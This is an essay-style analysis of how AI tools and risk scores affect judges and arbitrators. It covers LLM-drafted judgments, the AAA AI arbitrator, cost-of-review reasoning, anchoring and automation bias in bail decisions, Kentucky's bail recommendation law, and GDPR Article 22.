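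Writing reasons can also stop a bad decision, even after the judge has chosen a result. Judges say a judgment "will not write" when they try to justify the result and find that the precedents do not support it or one of the facts counts against it. A judge who has not yet announced the result can still change her mind.

A language model can remove this obstacle, since it will write several well-organized paragraphs justifying whichever order the judge asks it to. The abstract of *404 Justice Not Found*, an article on why AI and judging may be incompatible, opens with the remark that such text "sounds like a judge". A judge who would have got stuck in her third paragraph now reads a complete one and signs it. Hendrickx reports that an Indian High Court judge asked ChatGPT to summarize the case law to help justify refusing bail to a man accused of assault and murder. The judge may have had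 excellent grounds, but someone who has already decided and asks for support is unlikely to learn from the answer that he was wrong.

A draft also weakens the connection between the reasons and the decision. A judge who rationalises a decision at least chooses the reasons herself and must find them good enough to sign. With a draft, she may adopt reasons that never occurred to her for a result that a tool recommended, and the parties then read reasons on which nobody decided the case.

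### The comparison with law clerks

Judges can fairly reply that they have relied on other people's drafts for generations. American judges employ law clerks, often recent graduates who stay a year or two, and many clerks write the first draft of an opinion. Ferrari (2026) reports that courts in China already use software to draft judgments in certain contexts, and finds the American judiciary more cautious. If a litigant has no right to complain that a recent graduate wrote the reasons, it is not obvious why having a program write them should be worse.

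The comparison defeats the claim that a judge must compose every sentence herself. What matters more is the order of work. In the usual defence of clerks, the judge decides the case, tells the clerk the result and the main grounds, and corrects what comes back. A judge who gives a model the same instructions and checks its draft against the file is using it in much the same way. If she asks the model what the result should be, the comparison no longer helps her. (Nor does it help a judge who signs a clerk's draft unread, which wrongs the parties just as much.)

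A clerk can give even a careful judge warnings and explanations that a model may not. After two days with the file, a clerk can tell the judge that the planned ruling can't be justified in writing. If the draft omits a case, the judge can ask why, and the clerk can remember leaving it out. A model can also generate an answer, but that answer is new text that may not describe how the draft was produced. A careless clerk also affects only one judge's cases, while a flawed model can affect those of every judge who uses it.

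### Someone who answers for the decision

Researchers chose the points used in the recommendation for the man in Dane County, local officials chose the threshold, and staff looked up his record. None of them has to face him at the hearing. The responsibility argument is that one person must take responsibility for the whole decision, so that the man knows whom to question and the public can blame the right person.

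Some of the usual support for this argument is weak. An appeal court could reverse a program's order just as it reverses a judge's. The threat of removal adds little, because the law protects judges' jobs to keep them independent, and Congress has removed only a handful of federal judges in more than two centuries. Appeals also miss many erratic decisions. In *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (Vos, 2026), a lecture to law teachers, Vos recalls the irritable judges of the past, whose erratic decisions were probably appealed no more often than those of steadier judges today.

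It still matters that someone can ask a judge why she made an order. She has sworn to apply the law, her colleagues and the local lawyers know her name, and she may have to live with having jailed someone wrongly. These pressures are mild and may not always make judges careful, but a program is under none of them.

Responsibility also matters because a court does more than give an opinion about the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes theoretical authority from practical authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made give good grounds for believing it correct. A precedent also has practical authority, because the decision itself helps to settle what the law is. A program with an excellent record could earn theoretical authority, as a good diagnostic test does, but its record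 would not give it the power to bind anyone. Volokh's test of persuasiveness leaves out practical authority. The distinction shows that accuracy is not enough to make a program a judge, but it does not prove that only humans may judge, because a legislature could in principle give a program the power to bind.

A judge can take full responsibility for an order she made in two minutes, but only if she had a real chance to decide otherwise. If she had neither the time nor the information to disagree with the recommendation, other people made the choice, and her signature only lets the public blame her for it.

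### Hard cases that change the law

In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), a mother sued a driver after she saw his car kill her young daughter. California law then allowed a bystander to claim for emotional shock only if she had been in physical danger. The mother had stood too far away, but the girl's sister was nearer the car, so a few yards could decide which of them had a claim. The state's Supreme Court dropped this requirement and asked instead whether the driver could reasonably have foreseen the injury. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) points out that the court said no fixed rule could settle when such an injury was foreseeable. Later courts had to decide that case by case.

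A system trained on Californian decisions up to 1967 would probably have rejected the mother's claim, and it would have stated the existing law correctly. The same court had turned down a similar claim only five years earlier. Fuller thought courts needed to be able to rework their precedents in this way, because no judge can foresee every problem a rule will cause. He described judging as a collaboration across time, in which each court adjusts the law as new cases reveal more of the problem.

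Even Vos, who expects machines to take over routine decisions, doubts that they can develop the law as culture and society change. He told the law teachers that he could not imagine human judges giving up the final say in the most difficult and consequential cases. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (Van Grunsven, 2026) makes a philosophical case for a similar worry. It starts from Iris Murdoch's view that much of morality lies in seeing other people and their situation accurately, and argues that AI judging would make it harder for law to help people do this better. *Dillon* could be an example of such progress, because the court came to treat the mother's shock as a real injury even though no car had come near her.

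A system trained on past decisions can do more than repeat them, though. If asked, a current language model could write a good argument for changing the law in *Dillon*, including the point about the few yards. The formalism that Posner and Saran found in GPT-4o and GPT-5 does not refute this, because they asked the models to decide cases, not to argue for a new rule. But a court would still lack a person who has noticed that the law needs changing and has the authority to change it.

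Judges who look for bad precedents may become rarer if most cases pass through standard procedures. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses an article in which Re and Solow-Niederman contrast two stylised kinds of justice. In equitable justice, a judge applies the law to the individual case with some discretion. In codified justice, an official applies a standard procedure to a set of facts. Re and Solow-Niederman fear that algorithms will reinforce codified justice, although they accept that it existed long before AI. A court that relied mainly on codified justice could still overrule a bad precedent, but its judges would have less practice in looking for one.

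One can also argue against letting judges change the law at all. Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, which Sherwin discusses, assumes that judges make law and questions whether a single dispute is a good place to make it. A mother who has watched her child die is an unusually moving claimant, and the rule the court makes for her will govern thousands of people whose cases look different. Fuller's railway crossing illustrates the same danger. A legislature can gather wider evidence, but it may never change a rule that harms only a few people a year.

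The need to develop the law justifies slow deliberation in a small share of cases, mostly on appeal. Schauer explains that people tend to settle a dispute when the law is clear, so a disproportionate number of the cases that reach appeal courts are hard. (Appeals by prisoners are an exception, since they usually cost the prisoner nothing.) A judge who sets bail for a shoplifter will rarely change the law, so the need to develop it gives the judge little reason to slow down. But hard cases do not always look hard when they arrive. *Dillon* began as a claim about a road accident, and the trial judge followed the existing rule and ruled against the mother. A court that sorted cases by subject alone would probably have marked hers as routine.

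## The case for matching the pace to the kind of case

Courts already decide some cases in minutes and others over years, and few people think every case deserves the same care. Supporters of a varied pace would have judges rely on automated advice in routine disputes, or even let the tools decide them, but they need a way to identify routine cases before anyone has looked at them closely.

### Ways to sort cases

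The simplest proposal is to sort cases by the amount of money at stake. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, thinks courts may come to accept automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*. Estonia already has a semi-automated procedure, overseen by clerks, for money claims of up to €7,000, as a University of Galway legal researcher notes in *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (Stuff, 2026, republished from The Conversation). A court can check an amount in seconds, but the amount is a poor measure of how losing would affect someone.

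Sorting cases by how settled the law is would suit current models better, since GPT-5 scored perfectly on Posner and Saran's car accident problem. But a settled rule also covered *Dillon* when it reached the court.

Others would choose cases whose results a program can calculate. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time* (2026) reports that Vos suggests starting with personal injury, damages for medical negligence and the value of a minority shareholder's shares. Le Club des Juristes, which he cites on injury claims, is more cautious and recommends only that courts consider algorithms for them.

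France has tried something close to this, and the calculation proved less mechanical than it looks. The justice ministry's DataJust project set out to extract data from appeal decisions on bodily injury between 2017 and 2019. According to Soulier Avocats' *DataJust vers une justice prédictive*, the aim was to help judges put a figure on an injury and let victims compare an insurer's offer with what a court might award. The ministry's civil law department, the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau (2022), concluded in slides on the project that the work still needed a great deal of human supervision. Each decision contained a very large number of details to extract, and there were not many decisions. If a victim was partly to blame, for instance, staff had to type in the sum the court would have awarded if she had not been. A current language model would probably extract those details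 much more easily, but there would still be few decisions about rare injuries.

These tests often conflict. A bail score can be calculated, but the stakes are high because the defendant may go to jail. A £50 dispute between neighbours involves little money, but no formula can settle which of them is lying. Taiwan has piloted a tool that drafts complete rulings, including the verdict, in drink-driving cases. Those cases are repetitive, but they are criminal cases, so low stakes can't be the reason they were chosen.

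### Consent and a human appeal

Vos avoids some of this difficulty by letting the parties choose. In *AI in Arbitration* (Vos, 2026), a London talk, he compares courts with arbitration, a private procedure in which the parties pick who will decide their dispute. They can already choose the procedure and the applicable law, so he sees no great problem if they also choose a machine. A defendant in court has not chosen to have a machine decide the case.

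Vos names three obstacles to machine decisions in court. A program probably does not count as an "independent and impartial tribunal" under Article 6, although some lawyers disagree with him. The right to a human decision is so deeply entrenched that only legislation could change it. Nobody has yet built the necessary models and tested them for reliability and bias. Informed consent might remove the first two obstacles once Parliament had acted, but the program would still be untested.

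Parliament would also have to decide whether the loser can appeal to a human judge. Vos leaves open whether the law should keep this right in every case. If people could appeal, a court could decide quickly at first and slow down only for those who object. This protects people who know they have lost unfairly and have the energy to continue. But the woman whose builder kept her £800 may lack the time or confidence to appeal, however good her case.

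### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that runs private dispute resolution, applies several of these tests in practice. In late 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* explains that developers trained the tool on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and that it takes only low-value cases. The association considers it "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts, according to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026). ABA Journal reports a similar prediction that machine judging in courts would begin with short, document-based matters in which nobody's credibility is at issue.

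The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) divide the work between a program and a human arbitrator. The claimant files the case and pays $2,500. The other side has 10 business days to agree to the procedure. If it refuses and the parties already have an arbitration agreement, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. Otherwise, each side submits its arguments and documents, and the program summarises them. The parties can comment on the summaries. The program also selects an arbitrator from the association's list, although either party can object and get another. It then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft, and signs the final version.

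The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* confirms that the parties never see the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote most of it or signed it unchanged. They also can't ask the arbitrator to reconsider. For 10 business days after the award, they may request only corrections to typing and arithmetic. A party who thinks the summary misread a contract therefore has to say so before the award.

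Much of the timetable is time for the parties to prepare their submissions. The response to the claim and three rounds of submissions can take 40 business days, while the award is due five business days after the deadline for comments on the summaries. This may be why the association claims to save only 20–25% of the time but 35–45% of the cost of ordinary document-only arbitration.

Those savings come from early testing. As of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides must agree to use it. Requiring consent predictably limits use, because a builder who owes money usually gains from delay and has little reason to accept a faster procedure. The claimant will then often have to use the slower one. The $2,500 charge also makes the procedure too expensive for an £800 claim.

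### How much care a case deserves

Lawyers have a well-known way of weighing speed against care. In 1972 a US agency decided from a questionnaire and doctors' reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and stopped his benefits. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments ended. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three things:

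- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will get the decision wrong, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require.

The Court thought written evidence was usually adequate in disability cases because they depend largely on medical reports, whereas welfare cases more often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Eldridge could also have a full hearing later and recover the missing payments if he won. Both arguments have reappeared in the debate about automation, the first to support limiting it to disputes that can be decided on documents, and the second to support allowing appeals to a human. The second argument is much weaker in a bail case, because an appeal can't restore time already spent in jail.

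The Court did not reduce its test to a formula, but for a decision whose costs one can estimate, a simple version follows from comparing the total cost with and without further review. Let *e* be the chance that a quick decision is wrong, and *H* the harm an error does. Without review, the expected cost of errors is *e* × *H*. Now let a judge review the decision. She corrects a share *c* of the errors, but she also has a chance *n* of turning a correct decision into a wrong one. Her review takes time, and *T* is the cost of that time, including the delay to everyone waiting behind this case. The expected cost is now *e* × (1 − *c*) × *H* for the errors she misses, plus (1 − *e*) × *n* × *H* for the ones she introduces, plus *T*. Review is worthwhile if this total is lower than *e* × *H*, which means:

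*e* × *c* × *H* − (1 − *e*) × *n* × *H* > *T*

More review is worthwhile when it is expected to prevent more harm by correcting errors than it causes by introducing new ones, and the difference justifies the extra time.

Suppose a customer and a decorator disagree over a £200 fee, and in another case a court may detain a defendant for 20 days. All the numbers here are invented. In both kinds of case, 10 of every 100 quick decisions are wrong. Reviewing each decision for an hour corrects six of those errors but introduces one among the 90 correct decisions. Each review costs £100 in court time and £50 in delay to others. An error in the fee dispute costs £200. A wrongful detention costs £10,000, or £500 for each day in jail, and for simplicity a mistaken release costs the same.

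| Per 100 cases (invented numbers) | Fee dispute | Detention |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 6 | 6 |
| Errors introduced | 1 | 1 |
| Harm per error | £200 | £10,000 |
| Net benefit of review | £1,000 | £50,000 |
| Cost of review | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| **Is review worthwhile?** | **No** | **Yes** |

With these error rates, review pays for itself once an error costs more than £3,000.

The rule does not always favour a slower decision when liberty is at stake. Suppose the judge can do the review only the next morning, and 80 of the 100 defendants would have gone home after the quick decision. Those 80 spend a night in jail, which adds £40,000 to the cost. The total cost is then £55,000, which exceeds the benefit of £50,000. The court could release the 80 at once and review only the 20 orders to detain, but then it would not correct any mistaken releases.

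Real courts would struggle to estimate the numbers. In *Mathews* the parties argued over how often the agency was wrong, and the reversal rates they proposed ran from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that recipients appealed. The lower rate misses errors that nobody challenged, while the higher one covers people who had unusually good reason to complain. A court that stops reviewing small cases will know even less about its errors in them. To measure them, it would have to send a random sample to a judge for full review, which would use up some of the time it hoped to save.

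A stricter objection is that the rule counts only results. Someone who agrees with Fuller may think that the decorator has a right to put his case to a person who must listen, even if the hearing changes nothing. One could count being heard as a benefit of review, but any value assigned to it would be arbitrary. The rule is most useful to people who already accept that some disputes don't need a hearing and want to know which ones.

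### Cases that only look simple

The Galway researcher's main objection in Stuff is that someone has to decide which cases are simple. A compensation claim may look straightforward on paper and still matter greatly to the person who brings it. The documents may also leave out what makes a case difficult. If a tenant disputes a £300 cleaning charge, the court may see only an invoice and a contract that allows the charge. It may take a few questions to learn that she signed the contract in a language she could not read, or that the landlord charges every tenant for the same cleaning.

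Supporters can reply that the initial sorting of cases need not be final. Either side could ask to leave the quick procedure, and a judge could remove a case that turned out to be difficult. The American Arbitration Association allows something similar when both parties agree or when it finds that a case does not suit the procedure. This is a good safeguard for anyone with a lawyer, but to use it the tenant would have to know that her difficulty with the language might matter legally.

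Courts may also automate the sorting itself. TLT's *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026) says that a report by the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, lists case routing among the most widely supported uses of AI agents in the justice system. Sending a boundary dispute to the right court is clerical work, but if routing also determines who gets a human judge, a mistake can deprive someone of the hearing at which she would have pointed it out.

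### The queue and the quality of consent

Consent means little when the alternative is unbearable. A claimant who can have a machine's answer today or wait most of a year for a judge's may choose the machine because she needs the money for rent. Her consent is informed, but the state created the delay that pushed her into it. A government may also stop trying to shorten the wait for a judge once it can say that everyone has a faster option.

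But refusing her the choice would not get her a judge any sooner. If the program is reasonably accurate, she is better off having the option, and each person who takes it shortens the queue for a judge. The objection therefore supports limiting the wait for a judge more than banning the program. If she could get a human hearing within, say, three months, her choice would be much better evidence of what she wanted.

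Contract clauses are more worrying. Vos thinks it quite conceivable that clauses sending disputes to an AI arbitrator will become widespread. Two construction firms can negotiate such a clause, but a homeowner who signs a builder's standard terms will probably not read it, and she gives up a human decision before any dispute arises. The association's current rules guard against this by asking the respondent to agree again after the claim arrives.

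### Machines for the poor and judges for the rich

If courts send small claims to machines, the people affected will mostly be poorer, because people with little money tend to have disputes about small sums. The Galway researcher calls this a two-tier system and argues that only those who appear before a human judge exercise their full rights under Article 6. The researcher also doubts the savings, since people who distrust the machine may appeal more often and add to the backlog.

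The cost rule can make this worse if a court measures harm by the sum in dispute. A £200 loss may only annoy one person but cause another to lose her home. With the invented error rates above, review is worthwhile if an error would cost more than £3,000, and an eviction easily could. In Eldridge's own case, Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that after the benefits stopped, the family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The majority had put more weight on the fact that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need.

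A court could ask what losing would mean for each party, and give a slower hearing to anyone who would suffer badly. That would bring the rule closer to its purpose, though the inquiry takes time and rewards people who describe their hardship well. Skill at presentation already matters in AI arbitration. Dechert advises parties to use clear headings and put exhibits in a logical order so that the AI can read their submissions easily. This is easier for a firm with lawyers than for a plumber working alone.

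Defenders of the quick procedure also have a strong reply to the two-tier objection. The present system already has tiers, and a free decision by a reliable program would be an improvement for someone who now gets no decision at all. Businesses with plenty of money may also choose the machine, as the association hopes construction firms will. The objection is strongest against a rule that requires small claimants to use a machine while others keep their judge, and much weaker against an extra option that leaves the small claims court open, with fees no higher and waits no longer than before.

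### Dividing the work within a case

England and Wales has for now rejected handing whole cases to AI. In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, Vos's incoming successor, issued a position statement saying that AI must not determine the outcome of any case or displace the judge's reasoning, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up* (2026). The courts will instead divide the work by task. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told peers that she wants AI "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026).

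Quebec's Superior Court tried this division with 22 judges between December 2025 and March 2026. Its tools could revise and translate text, look up statutes and correct citations, but the court did not allow them to draft judgments or interpret the law. Droit-inc's *Les juges de la Cour supérieure conquis par l'IA* (2026) reports that the writing assistant accounted for 479 of the 893 sessions and that 89% of the judges wanted to keep the tools. Testers caught one invented result from the citation tool. No judge reported that a tool had influenced a decision, although a judge might not notice such influence.

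Dividing by task avoids the two-tier problem because every party keeps a human judge. It also works well for tasks such as translating or correcting a misspelt citation, where the judge can recognise a mistake. Birss relied on this in 2023, when he used ChatGPT for part of a judgment and explained that he already knew the answer and could tell whether the text was acceptable. Summaries are harder to classify because preparing one seems routine, but a summary that leaves out a hospital letter can decide a bail case.

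The position statement deals with this by requiring the judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Vos doubts this requirement will hold, because as the tools improve they will offer judges advice much faster than anyone can check it. He expects a judge facing 1,000 proposed decisions will end up approving them.

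## How a recommendation shifts the power to decide

A judge who must approve every AI output has the legal power to decide, but someone else may still control the result. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), a theory of how firms make decisions, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who knows little about a project could refuse a well-informed subordinate's proposal, but she has no grounds to, and will usually approve it if she trusts that they want roughly the same thing. Aghion and Tirole expected subordinates to gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or has to decide urgently, conditions that also apply to a judge with a long list of bail cases.

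The Utah judge who sets release terms alone, based on a paragraph from an officer and a criminal record, is in much the same position as that manager. If she follows the PSA because she knows little else, real authority passes to the people who chose its points and thresholds. A judge in Dane County hears from lawyers and may know more about the defendant than the tool does. A recommendation can still influence her, for reasons that have less to do with information.

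### Anchoring

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested American federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). The judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and said how much they would award him. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The request had no merit, since the injuries were plainly worth far more. The judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among those who never saw it.

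The $75,000 figure gave the judges no useful information about the injury, but it lowered their awards by 29%. This is anchoring, the effect of a first number on a later judgment. A PSA score, by contrast, carries some information, so a judge who moves towards it may be learning from it. Only movement beyond what that information justifies counts as anchoring, and in a real courtroom nobody can tell how much of the movement that is.

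Mistaken recommendations help to separate the influence of the advice itself from that of the facts behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which suggest a punishment calculated from details of the offence and the offender. Recommendations that were too high or too low because of calculation errors still changed sentences, although the errors revealed nothing about the crime. Some judges may have been anchored by the recommendation, while others may have trusted the calculation or thought they ought to follow it.

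Anchoring should matter most when a judge chooses an amount, such as damages, bail or months in prison. A judge choosing between release and detention can't move partway towards a recommendation, but seeing a score of "5 out of 6" before opening the file may still lead the judge to read an ambiguous police account less generously.

### Automation bias

An anchored judge makes her own assessment but starts from the tool's recommendation. A judge with automation bias accepts the recommendation without checking it as she would check other evidence. Suppose a clerk confuses two men with the same name, and the defendant's printout includes a court date that the other man missed. The judge might have asked for the record if the prosecutor had mentioned the missed date in argument, but she may not think to ask when it appears as two points in a printed total.

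Medical researchers can look for automation bias by comparing an expert's decisions with and without a tool's help. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathologists, treats errors that appear only with AI support as evidence of the bias. A judge, however, decides each bail case once, so no one knows what she would have ordered without the tool's recommendation. Researchers have to compare groups of cases instead, and they cannot identify which defendants the bias harmed.

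Judges may also respond more to recommendations as they receive more of them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations when more of her cases come with one. If real judges behave this way, a trial that gives them advice in only half their cases would underestimate its influence when they get it in every case. But the model assumes this effect, and judges who use a tool more could also learn where it goes wrong.

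A judge who has found a tool reliable can reasonably accept its recommendations without checking each one and spend her time on other evidence, just as she doesn't recalculate every figure in an accountant's report. This becomes a problem when the tool's errors are concentrated in one kind of case, because she will then stop checking the cases where most of the errors occur.

### Blame and the effort of disagreeing

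Bail judges have reason to be cautious even without a tool. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible. If a judge releases a man and he commits a crime, everyone can see that the decision went badly, but a man she detains has no chance to prove that he would have come back to court without trouble.

A recommendation adds to this imbalance. A judge who follows it shares the blame for a bad result with whoever designed or adopted the tool, but if she overrides a recommendation to detain, the blame is hers, and the printout shows that she was warned. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a person who later committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not match the risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist who could not see how anyone would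 release a person whom a tool had labelled high risk.

Some evidence beyond these anecdotes suggests that publicity affects judges. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges make harsher decisions after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That arrest does not change the risk posed by the defendant before the judge, so one explanation is that she expects more criticism if she releases him and he offends. This pressure should be stronger where judges face re-election than where the law protects their jobs.

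Disagreeing with a recommendation can also take more work than following it. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the state's bail recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The extra work is tiny in a single case, but it could matter more in a court that required a written paragraph for every override. There is a good argument for requiring reasons, since they make careless departures harder. But if only overrides need reasons, a judge can follow a bad recommendation without having to justify following it.

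### A model of the judge's choice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models these pressures. In the model, a recommendation changes what the judge stands to lose as well as what she believes, whereas economists usually assume that advice works only by changing beliefs. She suffers an extra penalty if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The penalty may come from an audit or public criticism. It may also be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and the recommendation can set the point from which she measures losses.

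Start with a judge who has no recommendation and must either release or detain a defendant. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that he will miss court or commit a crime if released. Let *D* be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved, and *R* the cost of releasing someone who does not. Release has an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*. She releases him if release costs no more than detention, which means:

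*p* ≤ *D* / (*D* + *R*)

Now the tool recommends detention. If she releases him anyway and he misbehaves, she bears an additional cost, *B*. Her rule becomes:

*p* ≤ *D* / (*D* + *R* + *B*)

Because *B* makes the right-hand side smaller, she now releases only people whom she considers safer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge rates the harm of a needless detention at 1 and the harm of a mistaken release at 3. Without advice, she releases anyone whose risk of misbehaving is 25% or less. After reading the file, seeing the scores and hearing the lawyers, she puts one defendant's risk at 20%. The tool recommends detaining him, but the recommendation is based on the same scores and adds no new information, so her estimate stays at 20%. However, if she overrides it and he misbehaves, she expects criticism, which she counts as a further harm of 2.

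| | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of detention | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 20% × 3 = 0.6 | 80% × 1 = 0.8 | Release |
| Tool recommends detention | 20% × (3 + 2) = 1.0 | 80% × 1 = 0.8 | Detain |

The judge's cut-off for detention has fallen from 25% to about 17%, so she jails the defendant even though she still thinks he should go home. If 100 defendants like him came before her, releasing them all would lead to 20 failures, or 60 units of harm. Detaining them all would needlessly jail 80 people, or 80 units of harm. She avoids a risk to herself by choosing the option that is worse for the public.

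McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra cost makes her follow the recommendation at least as often, and usually more. If the cost is large enough, she departs from it only when she is sure that she is right. They also show that in some settings a judge would make better decisions with no recommendation at all. (One remedy they consider is a tool that stays silent when it is unsure.)

Even so, a judge under this pressure may be better off with the advice than without it. In one of their examples, the judge and the tool each get one clue, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant misbehaves if the two clues add up to 1 or more, and the tool recommends detention when its own clue is above one half. With the costs used above, a judge acting alone causes a loss of 37.5 for every 100 defendants. Advice without any pressure to follow it cuts the loss to about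 19. If she is so afraid of blame that she never releases anyone against a recommendation to detain, the loss rises only to about 22.

That result depends on the tool's information being as useful as the judge's. The distortion can be much larger when the outcome is hard to predict whatever the judge does. The modest accuracy of pretrial instruments suggests that bail outcomes are often this hard to predict.

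The model also assumes that the judge makes good use of what she knows. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. With judges like these, pressure to comply might improve decisions. That would be a good reason to give the tool more influence, but the court should then acknowledge that it is limiting the judge's discretion rather than describe the recommendation as mere information.

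### Cover for a lenient decision

Blame can also push a judge towards release. Albright studied a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011. Soon after an arrest, a pretrial officer would telephone a judge and describe the case, and the judge would set bail within a few minutes. Even before the law, the officer could report whether a formula rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The law kept the same formula but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk.

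This let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges could already learn the risk level, so the law should have changed little if advice matters only because it informs them. In about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, she found that the law increased release without money bail by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a starting level of 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

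The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Few defendants near that line had received lenient bail before, so the increase amounts to roughly five or six more defendants in every hundred.

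In her most telling check, she looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no convictions, pending cases, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges could see without a formula that these people were low risk, but lenient decisions in this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say she had followed the legislature's advice. In the invented example, suppose this protection halves the harm a mistaken release does to the judge, from 3 to 1.5. Her cut-off rises from 25% to 40%, so she now releases a man whose risk she puts at 30%. If she had already wanted to release people like him but feared bad publicity, the recommendation gives her more freedom to act on her own view. It also gives the legislature the smaller jail population it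 wanted.

The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The advice came in a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, regardless of who would be blamed. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The study doesn't show what each judge privately preferred. More lenient orders also didn't necessarily reduce jail populations. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates.

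### The people who set the categories

Kentucky's legislature could change bail decisions without changing the formula, by choosing which scores led to a recommendation of leniency. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and the law recommended leniency for every score below 14. About 90% of cases qualified, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of them. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. With a cut-off of 2, the same predictions would have led to recommendations harsher than the judges' own decisions.

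The people who designed the formula also decided which differences between defendants the judges would notice. The officer told the judge that a defendant was "moderate", but not whether his score was 6 or 13. Albright found that judges treated defendants with scores in this range much alike, probably because they could not easily distinguish them over the telephone.

At the upper edge of the range, one point could change the recommendation. In the scoring table that McKay reproduces, a pending case adds 7 points, and a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse add 2 each. A man with all of these scores 13, so the law recommends releasing him without money bail. If the officer cannot verify that he has enough to live on, another point raises his score to 14, the label changes to "high", and the recommendation no longer applies. A judge who hears only the label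 may never learn that poverty changed it, and she is now more likely to require money bail.

Somebody has to set the thresholds for a tool's recommendations, and a legislature that does so openly has a better claim to set policy than a judge with a private threshold. But the people who set the thresholds can also change them quietly. According to Albright, Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may explain only part of the fall.

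### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law has faced the same problem, although the leading case concerned a loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A narrow reading would make the article easy to avoid. One company could calculate a score, another could have an employee approve whatever the score implied, and both could deny making an automated decision.

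In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. The agency also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender would generally not have known how the score worked either.

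The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that division of responsibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise the score would count as mere preparation, and the person it affected would lose the protection of Article 22. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

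The court in effect asked who had real authority. It considered how often the bank used its right to refuse the advice, rather than just whether it had that right. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. The same score could therefore have a different legal status if lenders regularly departed from it.

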